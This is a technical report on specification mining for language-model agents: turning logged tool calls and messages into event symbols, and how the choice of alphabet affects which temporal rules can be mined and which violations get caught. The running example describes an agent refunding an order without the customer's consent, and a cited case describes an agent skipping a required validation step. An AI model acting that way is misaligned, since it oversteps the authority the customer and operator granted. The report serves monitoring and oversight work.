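# Turning free-text agent actions into event symbols for specification mining

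## What specification mining needs and what an agent's log contains

Specification mining uses records of a system's runs to infer rules or automata that describe its behaviour. The rules are mostly temporal, meaning they concern the order of events. For example, a program opens a file before reading from it, or a service agent obtains a customer's consent before paying a refund. Engineers use mined rules to understand systems whose documentation is missing or outdated, and to check later runs for departures from the usual pattern.

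Specification mining comes from software engineering, where every recorded step was a call to a function with a fixed name. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to language-model agents, programs in which a large language model decides step by step which software tools to call and what to write to people. Much of such an agent's log is free text, which a mining algorithm cannot use directly. The algorithm needs each step to be one of a finite set of symbols so that it can recognize when the same event recurs. Some procedure has to assign these symbols before mining, and the choice of symbols determines which rules the algorithm can find.

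### Origins in program traces

*Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) introduced specification mining under that name. Tools that search a program for errors need a formal statement of correct behaviour, which programmers had been reluctant to write. The paper describes how to infer one from a program's runs instead. The method assumes that a program which has passed some testing mostly uses its interfaces correctly, so the patterns that recur in its runs are probably the correct ones.

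Their main example is the socket interface, the group of functions through which a program accepts network connections. One line of a trace reads `bind(so = 7, addr = 0x400120, addr_len = 6, return = 0)`, which contains a function name, named arguments and a return value. Their tool uses such lines to infer an automaton for the whole protocol, in which a program creates a socket, binds it, listens, accepts a connection, reads and writes on it, and closes it.

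Those lines could not serve as symbols because a learner of automata needs a finite alphabet, and a program that builds a list of arbitrary length can make an unbounded number of distinct memory-allocation calls, each returning a different address. Ammons and colleagues therefore reduced the lines in stages. An expert first stated, once per interface, which arguments change the state of an object and which depend on that state. The user then named a seed call, such as `accept`, and for each occurrence of the seed the tool collected an excerpt of the calls linked to it by passed values. The tool dropped arguments that carried no such link, such as buffer addresses and lengths. Finally, it replaced concrete values with standard names, so that sockets 7 and 8 in one excerpt and sockets 7 and 10 in the next both became the pair x0 and x1. The learner treated what remained of each call as "merely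 an atomic letter". The nine calls around one connection produced seven distinct letters.

They tried the tool on programs for the X11 windowing system. According to a manual, a program that takes ownership of the selection, the mechanism behind cut-and-paste, must pass along a timestamp from the event that prompted it to do so. Five of the 16 programs broke this rule. Two had real bugs, and three used the mechanism for a private protocol of their own, which suggested that the manual stated the rule too broadly. When trained on all the programs, including the violators, the miner missed the rule, so an expert had to examine the traces that failed and keep the bad ones out of the training set. The final automaton had six states and nine edges and closely matched the English rule.

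Much of the later work gave up general automata for small fixed patterns. *Mining Past-Time Temporal Rules* (Lo, Khoo and Liu, 2008) treated each method call as an event and searched traces of the JBoss application server for rules of the form "whenever these events occur, those events occurred earlier". *Javert* (Gabel and Su, 2008) described two kinds of miners. Miners that could learn an arbitrarily complex automaton needed a person to select the relevant events in advance. Miners that considered every event could only fill in templates, such as (ab)\*, in which a and b strictly alternate, or (ab\*c)\*, in which any number of b's fall between an a and a c. Without a person's selection, a general learner would have to try all 2ⁿ subsets of the n distinct events in the log.

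Javert finds small patterns across all events and then joins those that fit together. For example, it combines "open, read any number of times, close" and "open, seek any number of times, close" into one pattern that allows any number of reads and seeks, in any order, between open and close. Results varied considerably between programs. Gabel and Su assessed the patterns with at least four events and judged a pattern real if a flow of data linked its calls. By that test, 13 of 18 patterns from the storage library Hibernate were real, but only 5 of 35 from JGnash, a personal-finance application. Most of JGnash's false patterns came from boilerplate that builds the user interface, where calls happen in the same order but don't have to.

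Javert works without anyone picking events for it. Its inputs were Java method calls, logged by name without argument values, so programmers had already supplied the symbols by naming their methods. Javert accepts any finite sequence of symbols and would also run on an agent's log if someone first turned the agent's actions into symbols.

### What an agent's log contains

The log of one agent session contains several kinds of record. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) lists tool calls, model calls, executions of code in a sandbox, retrieval steps and handoffs to a human. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking agents against prescribed procedures, keeps only the tool calls and stores each as a tool name, a set of arguments, a result and a position in the sequence, so each record looks much like a line of the socket trace.

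The likeness holds for some agents. In *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025), Fournier, Limonad and David logged 290 runs of a small calculator application in which a manager agent delegates work to two others. For each symbol, they joined the agent's name to the tool's name. These symbols were enough to expose a fault in most runs, where the manager called the arithmetic tools itself although it was supposed only to delegate. A multiplication tool does only one thing, so its name identifies what happened.

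A tool's name often doesn't show what the agent did. A tool that runs shell commands can list a directory or delete it under the same name, and only the argument text distinguishes the two. A question, an apology and a false promise all appear in the log as `send_message`. The customer's replies are not tool calls at all. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) call this the vocabulary gap in *ATLAS*. They study an agent that breaks into deliberately vulnerable machines by issuing shell commands and reading the output, and they judge that learning a model from the concrete commands is probably infeasible in all but trivial cases. If two commands that differ in one file path count as two symbols, hardly any symbol occurs twice, which leaves almost no recurring events for a rule to describe.

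The opposite mistake is to treat two events as the same because they look alike. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *VIGIL*, a system that checks agents' actions as they run. An agent is assembling a perception pipeline for a self-driving car, and the policy requires the agent to validate an intermediate estimate of the camera's motion before any later step uses it. The agent skips that step and runs a format checker on the finished output at the end. Both operations could be called "validation", so an alphabet with a single VALIDATE symbol would not distinguish the check the policy requires from the one the agent ran. Li and colleagues describe raw execution logs as "semantically opaque", and their system identifies each artifact from the calls before it checks anything.

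Agents' tools also change while the agents are in use. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* treats it as an open question how to define a frequent pattern when event types appear, disappear and change meaning during deployment. Functions in the socket interface can change too, but not from one week's log to the next.

Some researchers obtain rules for agents without mining logs. The tool in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) uses a language model to extract stated rules, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an account, from the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the user's task. Mining instead recovers what the agent habitually does, which may include regularities that nobody wrote down and may omit written rules that the agent habitually breaks. Both approaches have to turn text into event symbols. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) also starts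 from a written manual, but still needs a language model at run time to turn the task description and the tools' textual outputs into events that a formal rule can refer to.

### Events, symbols and a running example

An event is one logged step of a run: a tool call with its arguments and output, or a message. Write E for the set of all possible events, which has no useful bound because messages and arguments can contain any text. A trace is the ordered sequence of events from one run, and a log is a collection of traces. An alphabet Σ is a finite set of symbols. The abstraction function

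α : E → Σ

assigns a symbol to each event, and so turns the trace ⟨e₁, …, eₙ⟩ into the symbol sequence ⟨α(e₁), …, α(eₙ)⟩, which also goes by the name of trace. The miner receives only this second sequence. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, define a function of exactly this kind for twelve public datasets of agent runs and end up with alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols.

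A single event sometimes contains too little information to determine its symbol. For example, "yes" is consent to a refund only if the preceding message proposed one. In this report, α may therefore consult earlier events of the same run when it assigns a symbol. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) similarly defines its abstraction over the whole history of events.

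α finishes before the temporal reasoning starts, whatever information it uses. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) separates these stages explicitly in a related setting. It first evaluates conditions on the content of calls and outputs, such as whether a returned file contains a certain word. It then passes only the resulting true-or-false values to a model checker, a program that decides whether a temporal formula holds. Because the checker doesn't receive the text, it can't detect a wrong value from the first stage.

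The example throughout is a small log from an agent that handles complaints for an online shop. The agent has four tools: `get_order`, `send_message`, `issue_refund` and `send_replacement`. The table shows four runs, each read from left to right, without the tools' outputs. The agent's question is the text it passed to `send_message`.

| Run | Opening | Look-up | Agent's question | Customer's answer | Action taken |
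|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | customer request | get_order(17) | "refund $40?" | "yes please" | issue_refund(17) |
| 2 | customer request | get_order(22) | "refund $15?" | "no, send a replacement" | send_replacement(22) |
| 3 | customer request | get_order(31) | "refund $40?" | "go ahead" | issue_refund(31) |
| 4 | customer request | get_order(40), get_order(41) | asks about a refund for order 40 only | "yes" | issue_refund(40), issue_refund(41) |

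Run 4 contains the fault. The agent refunded order 41 without asking.

The simplest α uses the tool's name as the symbol. Customer messages don't come from a tool, so they need their own symbol, `user_message`. Cho and colleagues similarly fall back on the sender's role and the type of content when no more specific rule matches. A second α assigns symbols by meaning and uses seven: REQUEST, LOOKUP, ASK, YES, NO, REFUND and REPLACE.

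| Run | Tool names as symbols | Meaning-based symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | user_message, get_order, send_message, user_message, issue_refund | REQUEST, LOOKUP, ASK, YES, REFUND |
| 2 | user_message, get_order, send_message, user_message, send_replacement | REQUEST, LOOKUP, ASK, NO, REPLACE |
| 3 | user_message, get_order, send_message, user_message, issue_refund | REQUEST, LOOKUP, ASK, YES, REFUND |
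| 4 | user_message, get_order, get_order, send_message, user_message, issue_refund, issue_refund | REQUEST, LOOKUP, LOOKUP, ASK, YES, REFUND, REFUND |

The left-hand column is the right-hand column with REQUEST, YES and NO merged into one symbol and the other symbols renamed. In the left-hand column, the customer's refusal is lost, and run 2 differs from run 1 only in its last symbol. The right-hand column also loses information. "No, send a replacement" is both a refusal and a request, but α assigns one symbol per event, so NO records only the refusal. Neither column keeps the order numbers.

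### Three rule templates

A rule template is a temporal pattern with blanks for symbols. The usual language for such patterns is linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds along a sequence. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) describes it and its version for finite traces as the long-standing standard. Three templates require only a few of its operators. The sign ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", G means "at every position from here on", and F means "here or at some later position". W means "weak until", so ¬b W a means that b does not occur before the first a, and does not occur at all if a never does.

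| Template | In words | Formula | Trigger | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence | no b until a | ¬b W a | b | an earlier a |
| Response | every a is later followed by b | G(a → F b) | a | a later b |
| Prohibition | no b after a | G(a → G ¬b) | a and b | none |

The trigger is the symbol whose occurrence makes the rule require or forbid something, and the witness is the symbol whose occurrence satisfies the requirement. Business process mining researchers call these patterns Declare, and they usually call the trigger the "activation" and the witness the "target", as in *Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes* (2020).

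The Response template requires that a trigger event eventually be followed by a given action. In the example from *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024), the trigger is a customer complaint and the action is a follow-up. On a finite trace, "eventually" means before the run ends, so a follow-up that arrives the next day in a new session counts as missing. As *Explain, Adapt and Retrain* (2023) points out, a trace with two complaints and a follow-up only between them satisfies the rule for the first complaint and violates it for the second. If no complaint occurs, the rule holds vacuously, and the trace gives no evidence of whether the system would have obeyed it.

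In a precedence rule, the later event is the trigger. "No REFUND until ASK" is checked when a refund occurs, and it holds if the agent has already asked the question. The response rule "every ASK is later followed by REFUND" is easy to confuse with it because both put the question before the refund. In run 2 the agent asked and correctly paid no refund, which satisfies the precedence rule but violates the response rule. Lo and colleagues make the same point about resources in programs, where every use follows an allocation but not every allocation leads to a use.

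The Declare literature calls prohibition not-succession, for instance in *SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* (2015). Under the rule "no REFUND after NO", a NO forbids any later REFUND, and a REFUND is acceptable only if no NO came before it, so an occurrence of either symbol tests the rule. No event can fulfil the rule, so the table lists no witness for it.

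Rules for agents often need to hold for each object separately. In Anand and colleagues' travel-booking example, the agent may not book a trip until it has checked the distance. The formula includes the origin and destination, so checking Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. With the meaning-based symbols above, "no REFUND until YES" holds in run 4 even though one refund was unauthorised, because the single YES comes before both refunds and the symbols do not link it to order 40.

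### Support and confidence

A miner generates rules by filling the blanks in its templates with symbols, and it needs measures such as support and confidence to identify which rules deserve attention. Support is the number of times a rule's trigger occurs in the log. Confidence is the share of those occurrences on which the rule held. In the running log, ASK occurs four times and a REFUND follows it in runs 1, 3 and 4, so "every ASK is later followed by REFUND" has support 4 and confidence 0.75. REFUND also occurs four times, twice in run 4, and always after a YES, so "No REFUND until YES" has support 4 and confidence 1.

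Support for a prohibition has to be counted on its trigger, which is NO in the rule "No REFUND after NO". The rule has support 4 if we count REFUND events but only 1 if we count NO events. The lower number better reflects the evidence, because the log contains only one refusal and the four refunds don't make up for that.

Lo and colleagues keep rules with confidence below 1 because traces are imperfect and programs have bugs. They argue that if a program behaves one way 99 per cent of the time and the opposite way 1 per cent of the time, the 1 per cent is a likely bug. In an agent's log, the exceptions could equally be mislabelled events, which are very unlikely in a log of method calls.

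Definitions of support and confidence vary, so published figures can't be compared without checking how each was defined. The table applies four of these definitions to the same rule, "no REFUND until YES", on the same four runs.

| Definition | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger occurrences, as defined above | 4 | 1.0 |
| Lo and colleagues: support counts the traces that contain the trigger | 3 | 1.0 |
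| *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP*: support is the share of traces that satisfy the rule | 1.0 | not defined |
| *Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes*: support is the share of triggers on which the rule held; confidence multiplies it by the share of traces with a trigger | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Much of the disagreement comes from run 2, which contains no refund. It adds nothing to support under the first two definitions and counts in the rule's favour under the third, as a vacuous success. Under the fourth, it lowers confidence to 0.75, even though no refund in the log broke the rule.

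## How the choice of symbols decides which rules can be found

The tool-name alphabet in the running log comes from merging symbols of the meaning-based alphabet. The merge makes some rules weaker, some stricter, and one impossible to break. The effect depends on where the merged symbol appears in a rule, so a designer can work it out before running a miner. The designer can also work out in advance the effects of splitting a symbol, leaving events out of the traces, and attaching identifiers such as order numbers.

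### Merging symbols

With the meaning-based symbols, "no REFUND until YES" holds for all four refunds in the log. If a single symbol, REPLY, replaces YES and NO, "no REFUND until REPLY" also holds for all four. This rule is weaker, because an agent that asked about a refund, received a refusal and paid anyway would satisfy it. The two rules have the same support and confidence only because the log contains no such run.

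The tool-name alphabet broadens the witness further, since `user_message` also covers the customer's opening request. Every run starts with that request, so every log satisfies "no issue_refund until user_message". This rule is trivial because it holds as a result of how the shop records its logs, whatever the agent does.

Merging a trigger has the opposite effect. With REFUND and REPLACE merged into REMEDY, the rule becomes "no REMEDY until YES", which holds for four of the five occurrences of REMEDY. The exception is run 2, where the customer turned down a refund and asked for a replacement, and the agent correctly sent one. Confidence therefore falls from 1 to 0.8.

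The two cases differ because of negation. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, call an occurrence of a subformula positive if it lies under an even number of negations, and negative otherwise. An implication p → q means "not p, or q", so p lies under one negation. In the precedence formula ¬b W a, the trigger b is negative and the witness a is positive.

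Merging a symbol with another replaces it throughout the formula with a condition that is true at the same positions and usually at some others. When part of an expression built with G, F, W, "and" or "or" becomes true at more positions, the whole expression can't become true at fewer. Negation reverses the direction of the change. So merging at a positive occurrence makes a rule easier to satisfy, and merging at a negative occurrence makes it harder.

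| Template | Formula | Merging makes the rule stricter | Merging makes the rule weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence | ¬b W a | b (trigger) | a (witness) |
| Response | G(a → F b) | a (trigger) | b (witness) |
| Prohibition | G(a → G ¬b) | a and b (triggers) | none |

In *Mining Quantified Temporal Rules*, Lo, Ramalingam and colleagues (2012) state the same principle for the precedence and response rules they mine from Windows programs. If a rule holds, it still holds when its trigger is made narrower or its witness wider. They use this to shorten the miner's output by removing rules that follow from others, since these usually add nothing.

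The principle assumes that merging doesn't give a rule's trigger and witness the same symbol. "No YES until REQUEST" holds for all three YES events. If tool names are used as symbols, both YES and REQUEST become `user_message`, and the rule would require every customer message to follow an earlier one, which is impossible for the first message of each run.

No event is needed to satisfy a prohibition, so merging symbols can only make it stricter. "No REFUND after NO" holds for the one refusal in the log. If NO is merged into REPLY, the rule becomes "no REFUND after REPLY" and holds for only one reply in four, because refunds follow the other three. If REFUND is merged into REMEDY, the rule becomes "no REMEDY after NO" and fails for the only refusal, because a replacement follows it in run 2. With tool names as symbols, the rule becomes "no issue_refund after user_message" and holds for two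 of the eight customer messages. A coarse alphabet therefore tends to lose prohibitions. But a prohibition that holds for merged symbols also holds for each of the symbols they combine.

These results are for rules without exceptions, but confidence behaves similarly. Merging witnesses can't lower it, because every trigger occurrence that had a witness still has one. Merging triggers averages the separate rules' confidences, weighted by support. "No REFUND until YES" holds 4 times out of 4 and "no REPLACE until YES" 0 times out of 1, so the merged rule, "no REMEDY until YES", holds 4 times out of 5. In a log with 99 refunds that customers had agreed to and one replacement they hadn't, the merged rule would have a confidence of 0.99. The replacement would then look like the rare bug that Lo, Khoo and Liu advise engineers to look for.

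When one symbol covers different operations, a monitor can report a questionable violation. This happened in a test by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026). *PrefixGuard* presents their system, which warns during a run that an agent is likely to fail. For runs of simulated customer service, the system learns 16 symbols from records of which runs succeeded. Each symbol therefore groups steps that are similar for the purpose of predicting failure, and these may be quite different operations. Huang and colleagues labelled the symbols by hand as read, write or other, and tested the rule "no two writes without a read in between". In one run, the agent restarted a phone with `reboot_device` and three steps later called `can_send_mms`, which checks whether the phone can send picture messages. Both calls had the same "write" symbol, so the monitor reported a violation at the check.

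The steps between them were `toggle_data` and `enable_roaming`. Judging by their names, these actions change the phone's settings, but their symbols counted as neither reads nor writes. With accurate labels, there would probably still have been a violation, but earlier in the run and for a different reason. The rule was still useful for prediction, since 35.3 per cent of failed test runs broke it compared with 6.3 per cent of successful ones, but it can't be read literally as a statement about reads and writes.

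Merging only triggers, or only witnesses, is rarely possible, because a symbol can be the trigger of one rule and the witness of another. For example, REFUND is the trigger of "no REFUND until YES" and the witness of "every YES is later followed by REFUND". Merging it with REPLACE makes the precedence rule too strict and the response rule too weak, because a run would pass even if the customer agreed to a refund and received a replacement. Two events can safely share a symbol only if every rule of interest should treat them alike, whether as triggers or as witnesses.

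### Splitting symbols

If merging loses distinctions, the obvious remedy is a finer alphabet. Let α′ be the finer abstraction function and h a function that merges its symbols, so that α(e) = h(α′(e)) for every event e, or α = h∘α′ for short. An event has the coarse symbol s exactly when its fine symbol is one of those that h maps to s. Every rule over the coarse alphabet can therefore be written over the fine one by replacing s with the disjunction of its parts. "No REFUND until REPLY" becomes

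¬REFUND W (YES ∨ NO).

The finer alphabet can express everything the coarser one can. It can also express rules that depend on whether a reply was consent or refusal, which no formula over REPLY can distinguish.

But a miner that fills templates puts a single symbol in each blank and does not form the disjunction. Over the coarse alphabet, "every ASK is later followed by REPLY" holds for all four questions. Over the fine alphabet, the miner tests YES and NO separately and gets confidences of 0.75 and 0.25. The same happens to "every REQUEST is later followed by REMEDY", meaning that every customer ends up with something: the confidence is 0.75 for REFUND and 0.25 for REPLACE. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the miner reports both coarse rules and none of the four fine ones.

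This loss occurs only when the split symbol is a witness. A disjunction in the trigger's place breaks up into separate rules:

¬(b₁ ∨ b₂) W a is equivalent to (¬b₁ W a) ∧ (¬b₂ W a).

A miner can thus recover "no REMEDY until ASK" as two rules, one about refunds and one about replacements, with supports of 4 and 1 instead of the merged rule's 5. The witness can't be split this way, because "every question leads to a yes or a no" doesn't imply that every question leads to a yes or that every question leads to a no.

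Some rules need a disjunction, such as "every occurrence of this event must be followed by that event or that other one". Lo, Ramalingam and colleagues found that 18 of 78 widely used rules for Windows device drivers needed one. Their miner could not express these rules, and they left disjunctions for future work. The alphabet in that study consisted of function names, which programmers had chosen with some care. Customers can agree, refuse, hesitate or change the subject in many more ways, so rules will probably need disjunctions more often if the alphabet gives each way its own symbol.

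A partial solution is to give each event several symbols. In the same work, a call that opens the file `usr.txt` for reading counts as "a file is opened", "a file is opened for reading" and "`usr.txt` is opened". The miner tries each description as a trigger, but only some of them as witnesses. For the refund agent, a customer's "yes" could count as both YES and REPLY, which would let the miner find the two response rules as well as "no REFUND until YES". Someone still has to decide in advance that REPLY is a useful grouping, and every additional symbol gives the miner more rules to test.

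Cho and colleagues compared alphabets with different levels of detail on their twelve datasets. The coarsest recorded only who sent each message and had two to four symbols on the datasets they tabulate; the default also used details such as the tool's name. They built an automaton from each alphabet and measured how far it could follow runs that were not used to build it. The automata followed these runs almost perfectly at every level of detail. On the runs of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software, an alphabet of two symbols scored 1.000 and one of 18 scored 0.999. These scores are little evidence for any alphabet, because merging symbols makes such an automaton accept more sequences.

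Predicting failure was a better test. On four datasets, the coarsest alphabet shrank to at most three symbols and no longer distinguished between tools. On these datasets, the default alphabet raised AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, by 0.05 to 0.20 over the coarsest alphabet. On the other eight, the difference was below 0.05. A coarse alphabet may therefore predict failure well enough but still be unable to express the rule that the agent broke.

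### Candidate counts and chance rules

A finer alphabet also gives the miner many more rules to test. If each blank must hold a different symbol, a template with two blanks has k(k−1) instances over k symbols. That gives 20 instances for the five tool-name symbols in the running log, 42 for the seven meaning-based ones, 380 for 20 symbols and 39,800 for 200. A template with three blanks has 6,840 instances for 20 symbols and almost 7.9 million for 200.

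Lo, Ramalingam and colleagues saw this growth when they let rules refer to argument values. Depending on the interface, between 2 and 20 per cent of the functions had more than 500 possible conditions on their arguments and return values. Their miner avoids most of the work by skipping rare triggers, since a rule can't succeed more often than its trigger occurs. For the device drivers, a minimum of 50 occurrences left about 70 per cent of functions with ten or fewer descriptions to check, and a minimum of 500 left about 90 per cent. However, this also excludes rules about rare events. NO occurs once in the running log, so a miner that requires even two occurrences can't find a rule about what the agent may do after a refusal.

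Computing time is the smaller problem. As the number of candidates grows, the evidence for each one shrinks, and more rules hold by accident. A log of 400 events contains on average 20 occurrences of each symbol if there are 20 symbols, but only two if there are 200. Let p be the probability that one trigger occurrence satisfies a meaningless rule by chance. If the occurrences are independent, the rule holds on all n of them with probability pⁿ, and the expected number of meaningless rules with confidence 1 is about

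k(k−1) · pⁿ.

The table works this out for one template on the log of 400 events.

| Symbols (k) | Candidate rules | Occurrences per trigger (n) | Chance of success (p) | Expected chance rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 380 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.0004 |
| 200 | 39,800 | 2 | 0.5 | 9,950 |
| 200 | 39,800 | 2 | 0.05 | about 100 |

The last row accounts for a rarer witness being less likely to turn up in the right place by accident. Even with p ten times lower, about 100 chance rules remain. The calculation is rough because symbols occur at different rates and events in a run aren't independent. Agents tend to go through the same stages in the same order, so many rules hold simply because one stage comes before another.

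In the running log, for example, 17 of the 42 possible precedence rules over the meaning-based symbols have confidence 1. Many of these follow from others. If every ASK has an earlier LOOKUP and every LOOKUP has an earlier REQUEST, then every ASK has an earlier REQUEST. Removing such redundant rules leaves six. One is "no REPLACE until NO", which means that the agent sends a replacement only to customers who have refused a refund. This rule is based on only one replacement, and a customer who asks for a replacement at the start could break it.

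Removing redundant rules shortens the list but does not make it more reliable. In the device-driver study, a confidence threshold of 0.9 and a support threshold of 50 produced 2,212 rules, of which 268 remained after redundant ones were removed. Raising the support threshold to 1,000 produced 156 rules, of which 37 remained. A high support threshold removes rules that arise by chance, but it also removes genuine rules about rare events.

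### Dropping events

Much of what an agent does is irrelevant to the rules that interest an engineer, and leaving those events out of the traces is an easy way to reduce k. It is also harmless for precedence, response and prohibition rules. A precedence rule requires an a before each b, a response rule requires a b after each a, and a prohibition rule requires that no b come after an a. Deleting other events doesn't change the order of the a's and b's. If an engineer drops 100 of 200 symbols, the candidates per template fall from 39,800 to 9,900, and every remaining rule keeps its support and confidence.

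Rules about the immediately next event are different, because they depend on every event in the trace. Temporal logic writes them with the operator X, "at the next position", as in G(a → X b). In the running log, "every REQUEST is immediately followed by ASK" holds for none of the four requests, because a look-up always comes between them. Without LOOKUP in the traces, the rule holds for all four. Adding events can also break rules. "Every YES is immediately followed by REFUND" holds for all three YES events, but if the shop began to log a fraud check before each refund, the rule would hold for none.

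A rule that contains the operator X doesn't always depend on how the log divides the agent's work into events. Huang and colleagues tested two rules about warnings that an agent receives when its output has the wrong format. One forbids two warnings in a row, and 13.9 per cent of test runs broke it. The other forbids more than two warnings in total, and 11.4 per cent broke it. Both formulas contain X, but the rule about totals uses it only in XF, "at some later position", so other events don't affect the result. The percentage for the rule about consecutive warnings would change if the log divided the agent's work into smaller steps.

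The automata of Cho and colleagues have an initial state and one state per symbol, and record only which symbol may directly follow which. To test how sensitive this makes them, the researchers inserted random symbols from the same alphabet into the traces at an intensity of 10 per cent. The share of a run that the automaton could follow fell by 0.11 on average over four datasets, and from 1.000 to 0.825 on the worst affected. The inserted symbols would have affected a precedence rule only where they happened to be its trigger or its witness.

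The state of such an automaton also depends only on the last symbol. Suppose the refund agent looked up the order again after the customer answered, whether the answer was yes or no. The automaton would be in the state LOOKUP either way. Because refunds follow that state in some runs, it would allow a refund even after the customer said no. If the second look-up were dropped from the traces, the state before the refund would depend on the customer's answer again.

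Dropping events can also hide what a system is still able to do. In *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions*, Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper describe a server that answers requests with a result when a resource is free and a rejection when it is locked. In a faulty version, a locked resource can never be freed, so the server never produces a result again. Keeping only the requests, results and rejections reduces both versions to the same diagram, in which a result always remains possible. This is true of the correct server but not of the faulty one, where a result becomes impossible once the resource is locked, and locking is one of the dropped events.

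Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper show that such conclusions carry over to the full system when, roughly, what can follow a shortened history matches what could follow the full one. For someone mining a whole automaton from agent logs, this means keeping events that change what the agent can do afterwards, such as a revoked permission or a closed account, even if no rule is likely to mention them.

### Identifiers

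"No REFUND until YES" misses the unauthorised refund in run 4 because the symbols carry no order numbers. A rule that catches it has to apply to each order separately: no REFUND of order x until a YES for order x. This rule holds for the refunds of orders 17, 31 and 40 and fails for order 41, so its confidence is 0.75.

Leaving out the order number also merges distinct events. The consents for orders 17, 31 and 40 all become YES, so consent to any refund can serve as the witness for every refund. Including the number in the symbol, as in REFUND_41, would restore the distinction, but each symbol would then occur only once, which is too rare for mining.

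Quantified rules avoid both problems. An event in the formalism of Lo, Ramalingam and colleagues is a list of values: the function's name, its arguments and its return value. A rule may fix one of these values with an equality constraint, for instance to apply only to calls that open a file for reading. A rule may also contain variables, which link the values in different calls. In the quantified rule "For every x, each call to unlock x must have an earlier call to lock x", x must stand for the same value in both places. The miner records every way in which a value in the events could be replaced by a variable. It then counts a trigger and a witness as a pair only if their variables stand for the same values. For a response rule, it needs to store only the last occurrence of the witness for each value, because that occurrence satisfies every earlier trigger with the same value, so it can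 count without comparing every pair of events.

Ignoring identifiers can hide real rules as well as real faults. Suppose a program produces the trace lock 3, lock 7, unlock 3, unlock 7. Without the numbers, the trace becomes lock, lock, unlock, unlock, which violates the rule that locking and unlocking must alternate, even though each individual lock follows it. The same problem occurs when an agent's log mixes several conversations.

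Slicing is another way to use identifiers. For each value of the identifier, the procedure collects the events that carry it, removes the value and leaves an ordinary sequence of symbols. Events without an identifier, such as the opening request, go into every slice of their run. The running log yields five slices:

| Order | Slice | "No REFUND until YES" |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | REQUEST, LOOKUP, ASK, YES, REFUND | holds |
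| 22 | REQUEST, LOOKUP, ASK, NO, REPLACE | no refund to test |
| 31 | REQUEST, LOOKUP, ASK, YES, REFUND | holds |
| 40 | REQUEST, LOOKUP, ASK, YES, REFUND | holds |
| 41 | REQUEST, LOOKUP, REFUND | fails |

Slicing works with existing miners unchanged. *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011) gives an algorithm that produces all slices in one pass through the trace, and suggests running property miners on the result. In *Mining Parametric Specifications* (2011), Lee, Chen and Rosu built such a miner by combining a slicer with a learner, which can be any conventional one. Slices can also be used to check a known rule. *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (2017) defines a trace as passing only if every slice passes. Slicing is especially useful when many users share one log. *Specification Mining for Smart Contracts with Trace Slicing and Predicate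 Abstraction* (2024) applies it to blockchain programs, whose transaction histories interleave the sessions of different users. In one example, the slices separate the rounds of a game.

However, slicing distorts the counts. "Every REQUEST is later followed by ASK" holds for all four requests in the original log. After slicing there are five requests, because run 4 contributes two slices, and the rule fails in the slice for order 41. The customer in run 4 did get a question after the request, but it was about the other order. Lo, Ramalingam and colleagues make the general objection that a slice that breaks a rule is not always evidence against the rule. They add that when an event contains the same value twice, it is unclear which copies to replace with the variable. For two calls f(1,1) and g(1,1), there are three choices for each and so nine possible slices, and the number can grow exponentially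 with the length of the trace. Agent logs with one clearly marked order number per event largely avoid the second problem, but not the first.

Two values can also be equal by accident. When a program frees a block of memory, a later request may receive the same address, and a miner will then connect two unrelated events. Lo, Ramalingam and colleagues reduce the problem by ignoring pairs of events if another event between them returned the same value, a sign that the address has been reused. In a shop's log, the number 40 could be an order number or an amount in dollars. A miner that only compares values might link a $40 refund to order 40, so it also needs to know what kind of value each number is.

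Some identifiers aren't in the event itself. The customer in run 4 answered "yes" without mentioning an order, and only the agent's question shows that the answer was about order 40. The abstraction function has to take the order number from the question and attach it to the symbol YES. If it attached both orders the agent had looked up, the per-order rule would hold for all four refunds and the fault would again go undetected.

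Rules about the state of an object need more than matching identifiers. The hand-written rules in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) can refer to values stored behind the tools, such as an order's payment method. *Mining Beyond the Bools* tries to learn such conditions from traces whose variables can have any type. It first looks for functions that describe how the variables change, then turns the results into true-or-false values that an ordinary miner can use.

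Huang and colleagues wrote five rules of this kind for a retail agent and checked them separately for each order, item or payment method. One rule was that an order's last confirmed status must permit the operation. Violations occurred in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful and in 19 of 94 failed ones. The researchers had derived the rules from the same failed runs, so these figures don't show how well the rules would work on new data.

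One of their cases shows that recording the order number is not enough. A customer wanted to return two items from an order and exchange a pair of boots from the same order, and preferred the exchange if only one was possible. In the failed run, the agent submitted the return first. This changed the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested", and the system rejected the exchange. In the successful run, the agent made the exchange first and the system rejected the return. Both agents tried an operation that the order's status no longer allowed, though every call concerned the correct order. A miner could find the rule they broke only if the symbols, or the values attached to them, recorded the order's status and whether the system accepted each call.

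## Symbols from tool names, typed arguments and outcomes

A tool call names a tool, the tool's schema gives each argument a name and a type, and the return often shows whether the call succeeded. An engineer can write fixed rules that turn these fields into symbols without interpreting any prose. Such rules always give the same event the same symbol, and anyone who doubts a symbol can look up the rule that produced it. To write them, the engineer must decide what counts as one event, which events to keep, how to order concurrent calls, and which outcomes and argument values need their own symbols.

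### The unit of an event

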